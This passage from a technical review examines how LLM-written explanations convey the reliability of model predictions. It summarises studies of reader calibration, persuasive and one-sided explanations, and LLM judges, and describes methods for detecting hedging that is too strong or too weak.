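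Two LLMs, Qwen2-VL-7B and MiMo-VL-7B-RL, received a plot of each recording and chose one label. In some conditions, they also received the set of labels, either alone or with heatmaps that marked the parts of the recording that pointed to each label. If a set contained all five labels, the full system referred the case to a doctor. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, as a range across the two LLMs.

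| Information given to the LLM | Heart | Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Plot only | 46–48 | 13–21 |
| Plot and set | 50–54 | 50–54 |
| Plot, set and heatmaps | 73–80 | 82–86 |
| None (the small model's first choice) | 74 | 86 |

Li and colleagues report accuracy with the heatmaps separately for sets with one label and sets with several. The table combines these figures and leaves out the 171 heart recordings that the system would have referred to a doctor. The small model's figure for sleep comes from a block that the paper labels as heart data, apparently by mistake.

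Li and colleagues emphasise that the sets improved on the LLMs' unaided guesses, but they don't compare the results with the small model on its own. An LLM that received only the set did far worse than the small model's first choice. On the sleep recordings it even did worse than chance, since picking a label from each set at random would have been right about two-thirds of the time, based on the average size of the sets and how often they contained the right label. With the heatmaps added, the LLMs roughly matched the small model, and only MiMo on the heart recordings was clearly better.

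One likely reason is that the handoff left out which label the small model gave the highest probability, so the LLMs had to choose a label based on their own poor reading of the plot. A handoff that included the set and each label's probability might work better, but the study did not test this.

Li and colleagues also selected 30 recordings for which the small model's first choice was wrong but its set contained the right label. They gave these to the same two LLMs and to ChatGPT-4.0, for a total of 90 answers per condition. The LLMs got 10 right with the plot alone, 4 when they also received the small model's wrong first choice with no sign of doubt, 27 when they received the set instead, and 79 with the set and heatmaps. The LLMs did slightly worse with a bare answer than with the plot alone, which fits the idea of confidence laundering. However, the selection favours the sets, because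 it leaves out every case in which the small model's first choice was correct.

The LLM also had to choose a single label, so the next reader no longer sees the set. With the heatmaps, when a set contained several labels, the LLM chose the right one 71% to 78% of the time. The 95% guarantee applies only to the whole set, so a report that named the chosen diagnosis "with 95% confidence" would overstate its reliability by 17 to 24 percentage points. To avoid this, the report would have to list every label in the set or state how often the LLM chooses correctly from similar sets.

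## What readers conclude about reliability from the explanation

A doctor may misjudge what probability "very likely" stands for, but an explanation can also change her estimate without stating any confidence. Four fluent sentences about why a child might have appendicitis may make the diagnosis seem more certain, even if they include nothing about how certain it is. Better probability phrases would not remove this effect, because it comes from the rest of the explanation.

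### Estimates based on default explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) examined each step from a model's reliability to the reader's estimate of it. Their 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, read LLM answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 (2022) and PaLM 2 (2023) answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o-mini (2024) answered trivia questions. All three models are old now, and newer ones may explain their answers more cautiously.

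For the exam questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They didn't show these numbers to participants or include them in the prompt for the explanation, which contained only the question and the answer. This setup resembles the bare-answer handoffs in the previous section, except that the same LLM produced both the answer and the explanation.

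The table compares the model's confidence with the readers' estimates. Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better, and an AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The "matched" rows come from a second experiment, described below.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
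| AUROC, model's confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, readers, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC, readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence separated them fairly well. Readers also considerably overestimated GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. For GPT-4o-mini, the model's calibration error and the readers' were similar in size. The model was underconfident, while at least half of the readers' error was overconfidence, judging by a second measure in the paper that counts only overconfidence.

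The choice of questions explains part of the overestimate. The researchers picked questions that covered the full range of model confidence, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o-mini was right on 63% of them, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Readers who knew from experience that such models usually get trivia right would have looked overconfident. The harder questions can't explain the low AUROC, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

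The results also suggest that readers discounted the confidence of the explanations. The default explanations tended to state the answer outright, as in "The answer is [A] Velocity." The ECE can't be smaller than the difference between the average estimate and the actual accuracy, so readers' average estimate for GPT-3.5 was at most about 80%. If a flat statement stands for 100%, readers took off at least 20 points, which makes their reading error negative. The overestimate came from the wording, and readers corrected only part of it. They also took off nearly as much from right answers as from wrong ones.

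Participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. When they answered the exam questions themselves after reading the explanation, they agreed with the LLM 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the LLM 39%. People who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were no better calibrated than the others.

### Stated certainty and longer text

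In the second experiment, 179 of the participants read explanations in nine versions. In each, the LLM wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, and gave long reasons, short reasons or none. The researchers assigned the versions without regard to the model's actual confidence, so participants could read "I am sure" even when the model had low confidence in its answer.

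For all three models, readers' estimates rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", so people understood the order of the phrases correctly. How far they misjudged the phrases is unknown, because no one has defined what probability "somewhat sure" stands for.

Longer explanations also raised readers' estimates, which were lowest for explanations without reasons, higher for short ones and highest for long ones. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 9, 34 and 115 words respectively. The extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for those without reasons. Both values are low partly because the stated certainty was unrelated to the model's confidence.

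Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers used length as a shortcut for judging accuracy. But the longer explanations also contained more arguments, so readers may have responded to those instead. Either way, the extra supporting text persuaded readers rather than causing them to misread the stated certainty, which was the same regardless of length.

Instructions to sound unsure sometimes made the explanations less accurate. GPT-3.5 answered a physics question correctly and was then prompted to explain why it was not sure. Its explanation included a baseless doubt about whether two carts that had stuck together would move in the same direction. A short version ended by giving a different answer as the correct one. An LLM that has to justify a low confidence score may therefore give readers false reasons for doubt.

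#### Matching the phrase to the model's confidence

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the stated certainty followed the model's confidence, as it would in a system that automatically rewrote explanations to match a score. They did not show anyone such a system. Instead, they set two cut-offs, p₁ and p₂, and kept only the ratings for which the version a participant had happened to see fitted the model's confidence p:

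- "not sure" if p ≤ p₁
- "somewhat sure" if p₁ < p ≤ p₂
- "sure" if p > p₂

In the table, matched wording improved both measures for every model. For GPT-4o-mini, the readers' estimates became better calibrated than the model's own confidence. This is possible because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results against actual accuracy, which can compensate for some of the error in the model's own confidence as well as the error from the wording. For GPT-3.5, the best cut-offs were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with a reported confidence of 60% came with "not sure".

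The researchers chose the cut-offs using the same ratings that produced the final scores, so the results probably look better than they would with new readers. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.203 and the AUROC 0.649. This average improvement is a little over half of the improvement from the best cut-offs, although the average includes some unreasonable choices.

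Length might also have contributed, because the matched ratings included short explanations and ones without reasons, both of which lower readers' estimates by themselves. But a third experiment with 81 people suggests length wasn't the main cause. The LLMs rewrote the default explanation at each level of certainty, and the researchers didn't vary the length. The readers' ECE with matched wording was 0.158 for GPT-3.5 and 0.195 for PaLM 2, similar to the second experiment.

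Participants' answers did not improve with their estimates. They could tell more often that the LLM was probably wrong, but they didn't know the right answer. A doctor who suspected an error could order another test, so matched wording might be more useful in a hospital than in this experiment.

### "90% confident" and "right in 180 of 200 cases"

An explanation can also give the reader numbers. *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) compared two ways of doing this with 86 people. The participants read about residents of a retirement village and an AI that predicted who was at risk of coronary heart disease. They saw a prediction with a short explanation and rated how likely they were to accept it, then learned how certain the prediction was and gave that rating again.

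One format gave the AI's confidence as 90%, based on its past performance. The other added a count of similar cases, in which the AI had correctly predicted that 180 of 200 residents (90%) with the same age, blood pressure and triglyceride level were at risk. Other versions used 65% instead of 90%, or 20 residents instead of 200. One group saw only the first format, another only the second, and a third saw both.

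Whether people accepted a prediction depended mainly on the AI's confidence. Participants' skill with numbers had no significant effect on how much the new information changed their acceptance. Participants rated explanations with either format better in several respects than explanations without uncertainty information, and they preferred the version with counts.

The preference for counts is a little hard to interpret. The format with counts also included everything in the other format, so people may have liked the extra information rather than the counts themselves. The group that saw both formats also always saw the one with counts second. Zukerman and Maruf measured acceptance and ratings but didn't ask people to estimate a probability, so the experiment doesn't show whether counts reduce reading error. They also chose the numbers themselves and wrote the texts from a template, without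 using an LLM.

Still, the count has an advantage whatever readers prefer, because "right in 180 of 200 cases" describes the model's reliability, while "90% confident" gives only its reported confidence. The two figures matched in this experiment because the researchers made them match. The appendicitis model in the first section had raw scores that were far too high in Regensburg, and an explanation that gave both numbers would have revealed the problem.

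A count also shows how much evidence there is. By a standard formula, 180 correct predictions out of 200 are compatible with a true rate between about 85% and 93%, while 18 out of 20 are compatible with anything from 70% to 97%, yet "90% confident" describes both. Zukerman and Maruf's experiment provides little evidence about whether readers noticed this difference, because it used only four of the eight possible combinations of predicted outcome, confidence and group size to keep the survey short. For the at-risk predictions, the larger group always came with 90% confidence and the smaller one with 65%, and for the other predictions it was the reverse. An effect of group size therefore can't be distinguished from a difference in how confidence affected the two kinds of prediction.

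### LLM judges as readers of energy forecasts

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested in *Quality Without Usefulness* whether narratives like those in section four help anyone judge a prediction. They again used the French household's electricity data, with 60 weekly forecasts from XGBoost. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each explained every forecast, using the type of prompt that had produced explanations with high quality scores in the earlier study.

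The same two LLMs then acted as the readers and were told in their prompts that they had only a limited background in machine learning. They made 2,730 judgments in five experiments, and no human took part. The results are therefore evidence about how LLMs respond to explanations and can't be used to measure people's errors in reading them. This evidence applies more directly to systems in which one LLM reads another's report.

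In the table, "without" means the judge received the forecast, its inputs, the SHAP values and the model's average error. "With" means the judge also received the explanation.

| Task | Correct without, % | Correct with, % |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how far off the forecast was | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| Same task, in the control experiment | 45.0 | 47.9 |
| Predict how the forecast changes with new inputs | 53.3 | 57.9 |
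| Judge the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Recognise a normal week as reliable | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Recognise an altered week as unreliable | 30.0 | 15.0 |

In the fourth task, only the five earlier weeks came with explanations, not the week to be judged. None of the differences in the first five rows is statistically significant, but the experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

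#### Judging how large the error was

In the first experiment, the LLM judges had to decide whether each forecast was off by less than 5%, 5–15%, 15–30%, or 30% or more. The right answer was 5–15% for 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge that always gave that answer would have been right 48% of the time, more often than the LLMs were in any condition. The prompt told the LLMs not to default to a "safe" middle answer, which may have lowered their scores.

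Some of the remaining difference comes from unreadable answers, which the researchers counted as wrong. These were more common with the explanation (38 of 240) than without it (13 of 120). Among the readable answers, the judges were right 46.5% of the time with the explanation and 46.7% without it.

This result isn't very surprising, because the explanation restated numbers that the judge already had, and the only error figures among them were averages over all weeks.

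#### The claim that explanations inflate confidence

The first experiment gives little support to the abstract's claim that the explanations inflated the judges' confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence was 3.33 when the judges had only the forecast and its inputs. It rose to 3.81 when they also received the SHAP values and the model's error, and to 3.92 when they received the explanation as well. Only the last increase tests the effect of the explanation, and it was far from significant (p = .62).

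The paper illustrates overconfidence by comparing average confidence on wrong answers in the condition with the least information (3.46) and the condition with the explanation (3.90). But the average was already 3.83 when the judges had the same numbers without the explanation, so most of the increase came from the numbers.

The second experiment provides better evidence for the claim. It repeated the task with a control condition, in which the judge received a fluent explanation of a different week's forecast. Confidence averaged 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The increase was significant with the right explanation (p = .002) and just missed significance with the wrong one (p = .051). The explanations probably raised confidence, but by about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

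Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text caused the increase, regardless of what the text said. The average effects of the right and wrong explanations did not differ significantly (p = .12), which is consistent with this conclusion but doesn't show that the effects were the same. The judges also responded differently. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose by 0.28 with the right explanation and by 0.09 with the wrong one. GPT-4o's confidence didn't change with the right explanation and rose by 0.09 with the wrong one.

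The wrong explanations also made claims about reliability. As in the earlier study, the LLM writing them was given the model's average error and asked how much confidence the forecast deserved. In the printed example, GPT-4o wrote that one can "reasonably trust the prediction" and should allow a margin of 25 kWh, but the forecast missed by 33 kWh. That advice would also fit any other week, so a judge that became more confident after reading it may have been responding to what it said. Separating this effect from that of simply reading an explanation would require a control text that makes no claim about reliability.

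#### Inputs unlike the training data

The last experiment produced the clearest effect. Lukassen and colleagues changed the inputs for all 60 weeks to values unlike the data XGBoost had learned from. They set the previous week's consumption to about 50 kWh in the cold season and about 330 kWh in the warm season, compared with about 177 kWh in a typical week. They changed the six weeks before that similarly. They then had XGBoost make new forecasts and the LLMs write new explanations.

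The judges flagged 30% of the altered weeks as unreliable without an explanation and 15% with one. The explanations described how the strange inputs had led to the forecast, and the judges apparently found this reassuring. Also, the prompt that produced the explanations still contained the model's error on normal weeks, which did not apply to these inputs.

Nearly all of the drop came from one judge, DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 55% of the altered weeks without an explanation and 29% with one. GPT-4o flagged almost none in either case (5% and 1%), so its rate could not fall much.

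DeepSeek-R1 also flagged fewer normal weeks when it had an explanation, 3% instead of 10%. This suggests that it became more willing to call any forecast reliable, rather than worse at telling the two kinds of week apart. The standard statistic d′ measures how well someone separates two categories, whichever answer they tend to favour. It was about 1.4 without the explanation and 1.3 with it, a small difference given how few normal weeks DeepSeek-R1 flagged.

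The harm to users is the same, since more bad forecasts pass without a warning. But if the judge can still detect unusual inputs and only flags them less often, a stricter threshold might restore most of the warnings. Lukassen and colleagues recommend showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation, which would not depend on the reader's scepticism.

### Human readers and one-sided arguments

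Two human experiments from 2026 tested whether explanations make people accept right and wrong predictions alike. Neither varied a stated probability, so both are mainly about persuasion.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. There were five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and each of the other four also saw a different kind of explanation: the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

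| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted, % | Wrong answers accepted, % | Share of accepted answers that were wrong, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| Argument for | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust". The rate of false trust was lowest among people who read arguments both for and against the answer, and they also accepted the fewest wrong answers. This makes sense because a model can argue for an answer whether or not it is right, so readers also need the argument against it to have something to check.

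The paper's broader claims don't match the table, however. According to the introduction, reasoning and one-sided arguments increased the rate of false trust compared with the answer alone, but that rate was highest among people who saw only the answer. According to the abstract, only two-sided arguments helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the full reasoning accepted right answers at a rate 21 percentage points higher than wrong ones, the same gap as for people who saw both sides. The gap was 6 points for people who saw only the answer.

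Chance could also explain the differences, since each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgments and two groups of that size could easily differ by 10 points. The drop in accepted wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven judgments. Giving arguments for and against is a promising format, but this experiment doesn't establish that it works better than the others.

Participants were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They found one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Developers who choose explanations by asking users which are helpful could therefore end up with the more persuasive ones.

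*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment on easier decisions. The 320 participants decided whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Some saw only GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 70% of the time. Others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of similar length. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

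People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction (p = .03). The persuasive version had a similar but weaker effect, and the extreme version had no significant effect. This is the clearest evidence from human participants that explanatory text can persuade by itself, but the neutral explanation also contained reasons, so people may have been responding to those rather than to the mere presence of text.

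The extra reliance did not make people more accurate. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the change in accuracy depends on how much more often people follow it when it is right and when it is wrong:

$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = a\,\Delta\text{followed}_{\text{right}} - (1-a)\,\Delta\text{followed}_{\text{wrong}}$$

With *a* = 0.7, following both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often would raise accuracy by only 2 points, an increase this experiment could easily have missed. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, reliance on wrong predictions would have to rise more than twice as much as reliance on right ones. An exploratory analysis found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

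The explanations had no detectable effect on how well people's confidence in their own decisions matched their accuracy. No group saw a measure of how uncertain each prediction was. Marusich and colleagues had provided such a measure in an earlier experiment with cases from the same two datasets, and people made better decisions with it than with the prediction alone.

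## Checks that detect a mismatch between wording and reliability

A developer can compare an explanation's words with the confidence the upstream model reported, or with how often such outputs turn out to be right. The reported confidence is available as soon as the LLM has written the explanation, but outcomes can take much longer. If a model predicts deaths within a year, a developer may have to wait a year to check its latest predictions.

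| Check | Input | Output | Needs outcomes? | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the words against reported confidence | Explanations, upstream scores, a value for each hedge | Size and direction of the wording error | No | Errors in the upstream scores |
| Change only the reported confidence | The explaining LLM and its prompt | Whether the wording follows the score | No | Wording that is in the right order but always too strong |
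| Compare each phrase with outcomes | Explanations, upstream scores, outcomes | Upstream error and wording error, separately | Yes | Changes in the patients or the model since the test |
| Compare a rewritten text with its source | Both texts | Hedges lost, added or changed | No | Errors already in the source |

### Scoring the words against reported confidence

Yona and colleagues provide a formula for this check. They split an answer into its assertions, so that "Barack Obama is an American politician. I think he was born in 1961" contains two. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between the decisiveness of each assertion A (how likely it sounds to a reader) and the model's confidence in it:

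$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\,\big|$$

Yona and colleagues tested two GPT and three Gemini models from 2023 and 2024 on factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, even when their repeated answers contradicted each other. The researchers scored how well each model's wording matched its confidence, giving every level of confidence equal weight so that a model that is usually confident wouldn't score well by luck. A model that always answers flatly scores 0.5, and the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two question sets, but nearly all the other scores stayed below 0.60. The hedges the models produced had little to do with their confidence.

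These results are worse than a comparison with 0.5 suggests. A model that called every answer a toss-up would have an average gap of 0.25 and score 0.75 under the formula, more than any model in the study. The paper also gives 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness, but if the random levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score is about 0.67. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the wording follows the confidence, and it should be compared with what a single fixed phrase would have scored. The highest-scoring fixed phrase is the one closest to the median reported confidence.

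To check an explaining LLM, a developer can replace the model's own confidence with the upstream score. This is easier than the original method, which estimates the confidence from repeated answers. In the first section's example, where "very likely" (0.95) described a score of 0.80, the faithfulness is 0.85. The sign of the gap is also useful, because +0.15 shows that the wording is too strong, while the faithfulness score would be the same if the wording were too weak by the same amount.

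Plain facts, such as a patient's temperature, can distort the result because an explanation usually contains many of them and they lower the average gap. Suppose an explanation states four facts correctly and adds "the child has appendicitis", for which the upstream model's reported confidence was only 0.55. The gap is 0.45 for the diagnosis and zero for each fact, so the average gap is 0.09 and the faithfulness is 0.91. Scoring only the claim about the prediction avoids this distortion.

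The decisiveness and the upstream score must also refer to the same event. If a model outputs a 5% risk of appendicitis and the LLM writes that appendicitis is "very unlikely", a tool that measures how certain the text sounds might return 0.95. That looks like a large error compared with 0.05, even though the sentence is accurate. The tool has to estimate the probability of appendicitis that the text conveys.

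### Tools that convert hedges to scores

If the LLM chooses from a fixed list of phrases, a table gives the value of each one. Free prose contains hedges that no table lists, so checking it requires a tool that can score whole sentences. Yona and colleagues used Gemini Ultra as an LLM judge. When they inserted common phrases into 100 answers, the judge's average scores broadly agreed with the survey of 123 people described in the second section.

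Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, used a similar judge on answers from 80 LLMs to difficult multiple-choice questions. Each LLM had to hedge where it was unsure and give its confidence as a number. The researchers deleted the number before Llama 4 Maverick read the question and answer and scored the answer from 0 to 1. Four examples in the judge's prompt set the scale, including an answer with "I think" that scored 0.8 and one naming two possibilities that scored 0.5.

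On average, the judge's scores predicted which answers were right better than the LLMs' own numbers did. But the judge's scores worked suspiciously well for some weak models. Gemma-3-1B got 17.5% of the questions right, and its own numbers barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.513), while the judge's scores separated them much better (0.754). Tao, Dong and colleagues suggest that weak models often ignored the instructions, and that the judge gave the resulting answers low scores.

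The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, might also have recognised wrong answers, since it got 79% of the questions right when the researchers tested it like the other models. It was prompted to look only at the answer, but Belem and colleagues found in 2024 that LLMs attach lower numbers to the same hedge when the statement is false. If that happened here, the scores partly reflect the judge's opinion of the answer and are a poor measure of the wording.

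Tao, Dong and colleagues tested the judge, but their test could not detect this problem. It used 13 hedges in sentences about everyday matters that no reader could verify, such as whether someone's boss owns a blue car. The judge put the hedges in a sensible order, but the prompt was different from the one used to score the answers. The researchers acknowledge that the test was small. A better test would replace the right answer in a hedged sentence with a wrong one and check whether the score falls. A developer scoring explanations can also reduce the risk by showing the judge only the sentence about the prediction, without the patient's data.

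Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, built a smaller tool by training DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to predict how confident an answer sounds to people. For the training data, they had four LLMs answer trivia questions at five levels of confidence, and paid people to rate from 0 to 100 how confident each answer sounded. The table shows typical errors on 1,622 test answers, calculated as the square root of the paper's mean squared errors.

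| Tool | Typical error, points |
|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa, trained on human ratings | 7 |
| DistilRoBERTa, trained on the levels the LLMs had to express | 9 |
| GPT-5 with a simple prompt | 14 |
| GPT-5 with the prompt by Yona and colleagues | 17 |
| GPT-5-mini with the prompt by Yona and colleagues | 20 |

DistilRoBERTa scored a full set of answers in about a second on a local machine, while GPT-5 took over ten minutes and cost up to three dollars.

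The 7-point error probably makes the tool look better than it is. Tao, Yeh and colleagues removed ratings that were far from the average for an answer's level, then kept only answers with at least three ratings left. About a quarter of the 50,000 ratings remained after the first step, so the test consists of answers that people mostly agreed on. The test also includes 988 answers with moderate confidence but only 64 with high confidence, so it is weak evidence that the tool can distinguish "very likely" from "almost certain". Since all the answers concern trivia, a hospital would need to test the tool on its own reports before using it.

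With a 7-point error, the tool could flag an explanation whose wording is 20 points too strong but would often miss one that is 5 points too strong. Averaging over many explanations reduces the random part of this error but not a consistent bias, such as always scoring a certain phrase too high.

### Changing only the reported confidence

A low average wording error can hide the fact that an LLM ignores the score. If most upstream scores are near 0.80, an LLM that always writes "likely" will look accurate. A more direct test is to take one case and change only the reported confidence:

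1. Make three copies of the prompt that differ only in the reported confidence, for example 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95.
2. Generate several explanations from each copy, because the wording can vary between runs.
3. Delete any probabilities that the LLM copied into the text. Otherwise, a judge could sort the explanations by the numbers.
4. Have a person or an LLM judge compare the explanations in pairs, without knowing which score belongs to which.
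5. Repeat this with other cases and count how often the wording gets stronger with each increase in the score.

If the wording is the same at all three levels, it contains no information about the confidence. If only 0.95 produces stronger wording, readers can recognise very confident predictions but can't tell a near coin-flip from a fairly confident prediction. Three different explanations in random order have a one in six chance of being in the right order, so one success is weak evidence. In 20 cases, about three would be right by chance.

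The ordering test by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues applies the same idea to phrases from a list. Neither test detects wording that is in the right order but always too strong.

The test can also make the LLM look worse than it is if the prompt includes SHAP values. In the fourth section's example, the SHAP values accounted for a rise from 10% to 30%. If the developer changes the prediction to 75%, they no longer account for it, and the LLM may hedge because of the contradiction. Leaving the SHAP values out avoids this, but the test then no longer uses the real prompt. The developer could also compare real cases with similar inputs and different scores.

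A variation of this test checks whether the text conveys predictive uncertainty. It keeps the probability at 0.75 and changes the interval around it, for example from 0.70–0.80 to 0.45–0.95. If the wording stays the same, the reader can't tell from it that the second estimate is much less precise. This test would also help settle whether GPT-5.4, as discussed in the third section, was describing uncertainty about the event rather than the spread of the estimates.

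#### A judge for comparing two texts

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, developed an LLM judge that could do the comparisons in step 4. They showed GPT-5.4-mini two texts labelled A and B and asked which stated the main finding with more certainty. It chose from five options, ranging from "clearly A" to "clearly B". They then reversed the order and asked again, because LLM judges often favour a text for its position. If the two answers favoured different texts, they counted the pair as a tie.

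The judge was compared with 129 people who rated 240 pairs of texts. Its agreement in ranking with the average human rating was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, while a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.34. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one person, but that is a low standard because people agreed only weakly with each other (Krippendorff's α was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Its verdict on a single pair deserves little weight, but its average over many pairs is more informative.

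Belem, Wu and colleagues found that comparing two texts works better than scoring each one separately. Older tools based on BERT, another small language model, gave nearly every text a high score and often missed the difference between moderate and high certainty. However, the researchers tested the comparison only on texts that made the same underlying claim. That condition holds for explanations of the same prediction at three confidence levels, but not for explanations of different patients.

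### Comparing each phrase with outcomes

None of the checks described so far can show that an upstream score is wrong. To test the scores, an evaluator can collect all the outputs that an LLM described with the same phrase and count how many were correct.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an LLM called 100 outputs "very likely" and 72 of them were right. The mean reported confidence was 0.85, and the phrase stands for 0.95 on the scale in use. The phrase overstates reliability by 23 points, which separate into wording error and upstream error:

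$$0.95 - 0.72 = \underbrace{(0.95 - 0.85)}_{\text{wording: }+0.10} + \underbrace{(0.85 - 0.72)}_{\text{upstream: }+0.13}$$

The developers need to fix both the wording and the scores. Choosing a phrase that stands for 0.85 would remove the wording error but leave the text 13 points too confident. If they recalibrated the scores to 0.72 but the LLM kept writing "very likely", the whole 23-point gap would remain, and all of it would be wording error.

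With only 100 outputs, the share that proved right is itself uncertain. The usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{100}} \approx 0.09$$

so the true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.81, and the upstream error anywhere from 4 to 22 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 310 outputs with the same phrase. For a phrase that the LLM seldom uses, that could take years.

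The wording error doesn't have this margin, because calculating it requires no outcomes. But it depends on the scale, as the second section explained. If the scale set "very likely" at 85%, the human average, the wording error in this example would be zero, but the upstream error would still be 13 points.

Sorting the outputs behind a phrase by reported confidence also helps. The 100 outputs might consist of 50 with a score of 0.75, of which 29 were right, and 50 with a score of 0.95, of which 43 were right. "Very likely" would then cover both predictions that are right 58% of the time and ones that are right 86% of the time. The average wording error of 10 points would also be misleading, because the phrase overstates the first group's score by 20 points and matches the second group's score exactly.

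Without the reported confidence, the check can't separate errors in the confidence from errors in the wording, and it misses both if they cancel out. Tao, Yeh and colleagues, for example, converted hedges to scores and compared the scores with how often the answers were correct, using the ECE, which combines all phrases in one figure. For GPT-5-mini's answers to one set of difficult trivia questions, the ECE was 0.48 for the wording and 0.29 for a confidence number that the model gave when asked. On another question set, the wording did better than the number (0.25 compared with 0.32). These figures measure the gap between the wording and actual accuracy, but not how much of it comes from GPT-5-mini's confidence and how much from its choice of words. With a separate upstream model, the developer has the reported confidence and can tell the two apart.

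Outcomes can also be misleading when people act on the explanation. If a doctor reads that a patient is "very likely" to deteriorate and treats her successfully, the prediction counts as wrong even though it may have been reasonable. And if only patients with alarming reports get a definitive test, nobody learns how many of the patients with reassuring reports were ill. A hospital can avoid both problems by running the system for a while and storing its explanations without showing them to anyone. It would still need to repeat the check after any change to the upstream model, the explaining LLM or the mix of patients.

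### Comparing a rewritten text with its source

If another LLM shortens or simplifies an explanation, one can check the new text against the original without knowing the upstream score or the outcome. This check resembles the comparison of narratives with SHAP tables in the fourth section, except that here the source is also prose.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, did this with a list of 91 hedges and other cues from medical notes. Their program finds a cue and links it to a condition in the same sentence. From "no evidence of pneumonia", for example, it extracts the pair "no evidence of" and "pneumonia". The list sorts cues into five levels:

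| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no", "negative for" |
| Probably present | "likely", "suspicious for", "concerning for" |
| Possibly present | "may", "cannot exclude" |
| Undetermined | "unclear", "difficult to assess" |
| Only something to check | "rule out", "concern for" |

The researchers applied the program to 1,200 medical documents and found 9,184 pairs. Three LLMs then summarised the documents for other clinicians or rewrote them for patients. When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, the LLMs kept the original level less than half the time and turned roughly two in five pairs into definite statements.

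Fixed rules give the same result every time and avoid using one LLM to check another. But two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged only 82% of a sample of 891 pairs to be correct. If the program links a hedge to the wrong condition in the source, an accurate summary can appear to have dropped that hedge. A strict list can also exaggerate small changes. "Concerning for" and "concern for" are three levels apart, although some doctors probably use them to mean nearly the same thing. The check also misses any change within a level, such as replacing "suspicious for" with "likely".

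Belem, Wu and colleagues used their judge in a similar way to compare single sentences with paraphrases by five LLMs. Depending on the model, it found a change in certainty in 38% to 64% of sentences from scientific articles and 24% to 38% of sentences from radiology reports. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to increase the certainty than to reduce it. Some of these changes may be mistakes by the judge, but random mistakes would go in both directions about equally often, so the upward bias is probably real. The changes can also accumulate. In the medical sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5 increased the certainty of 20% after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

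#### Lists of questions about certainty

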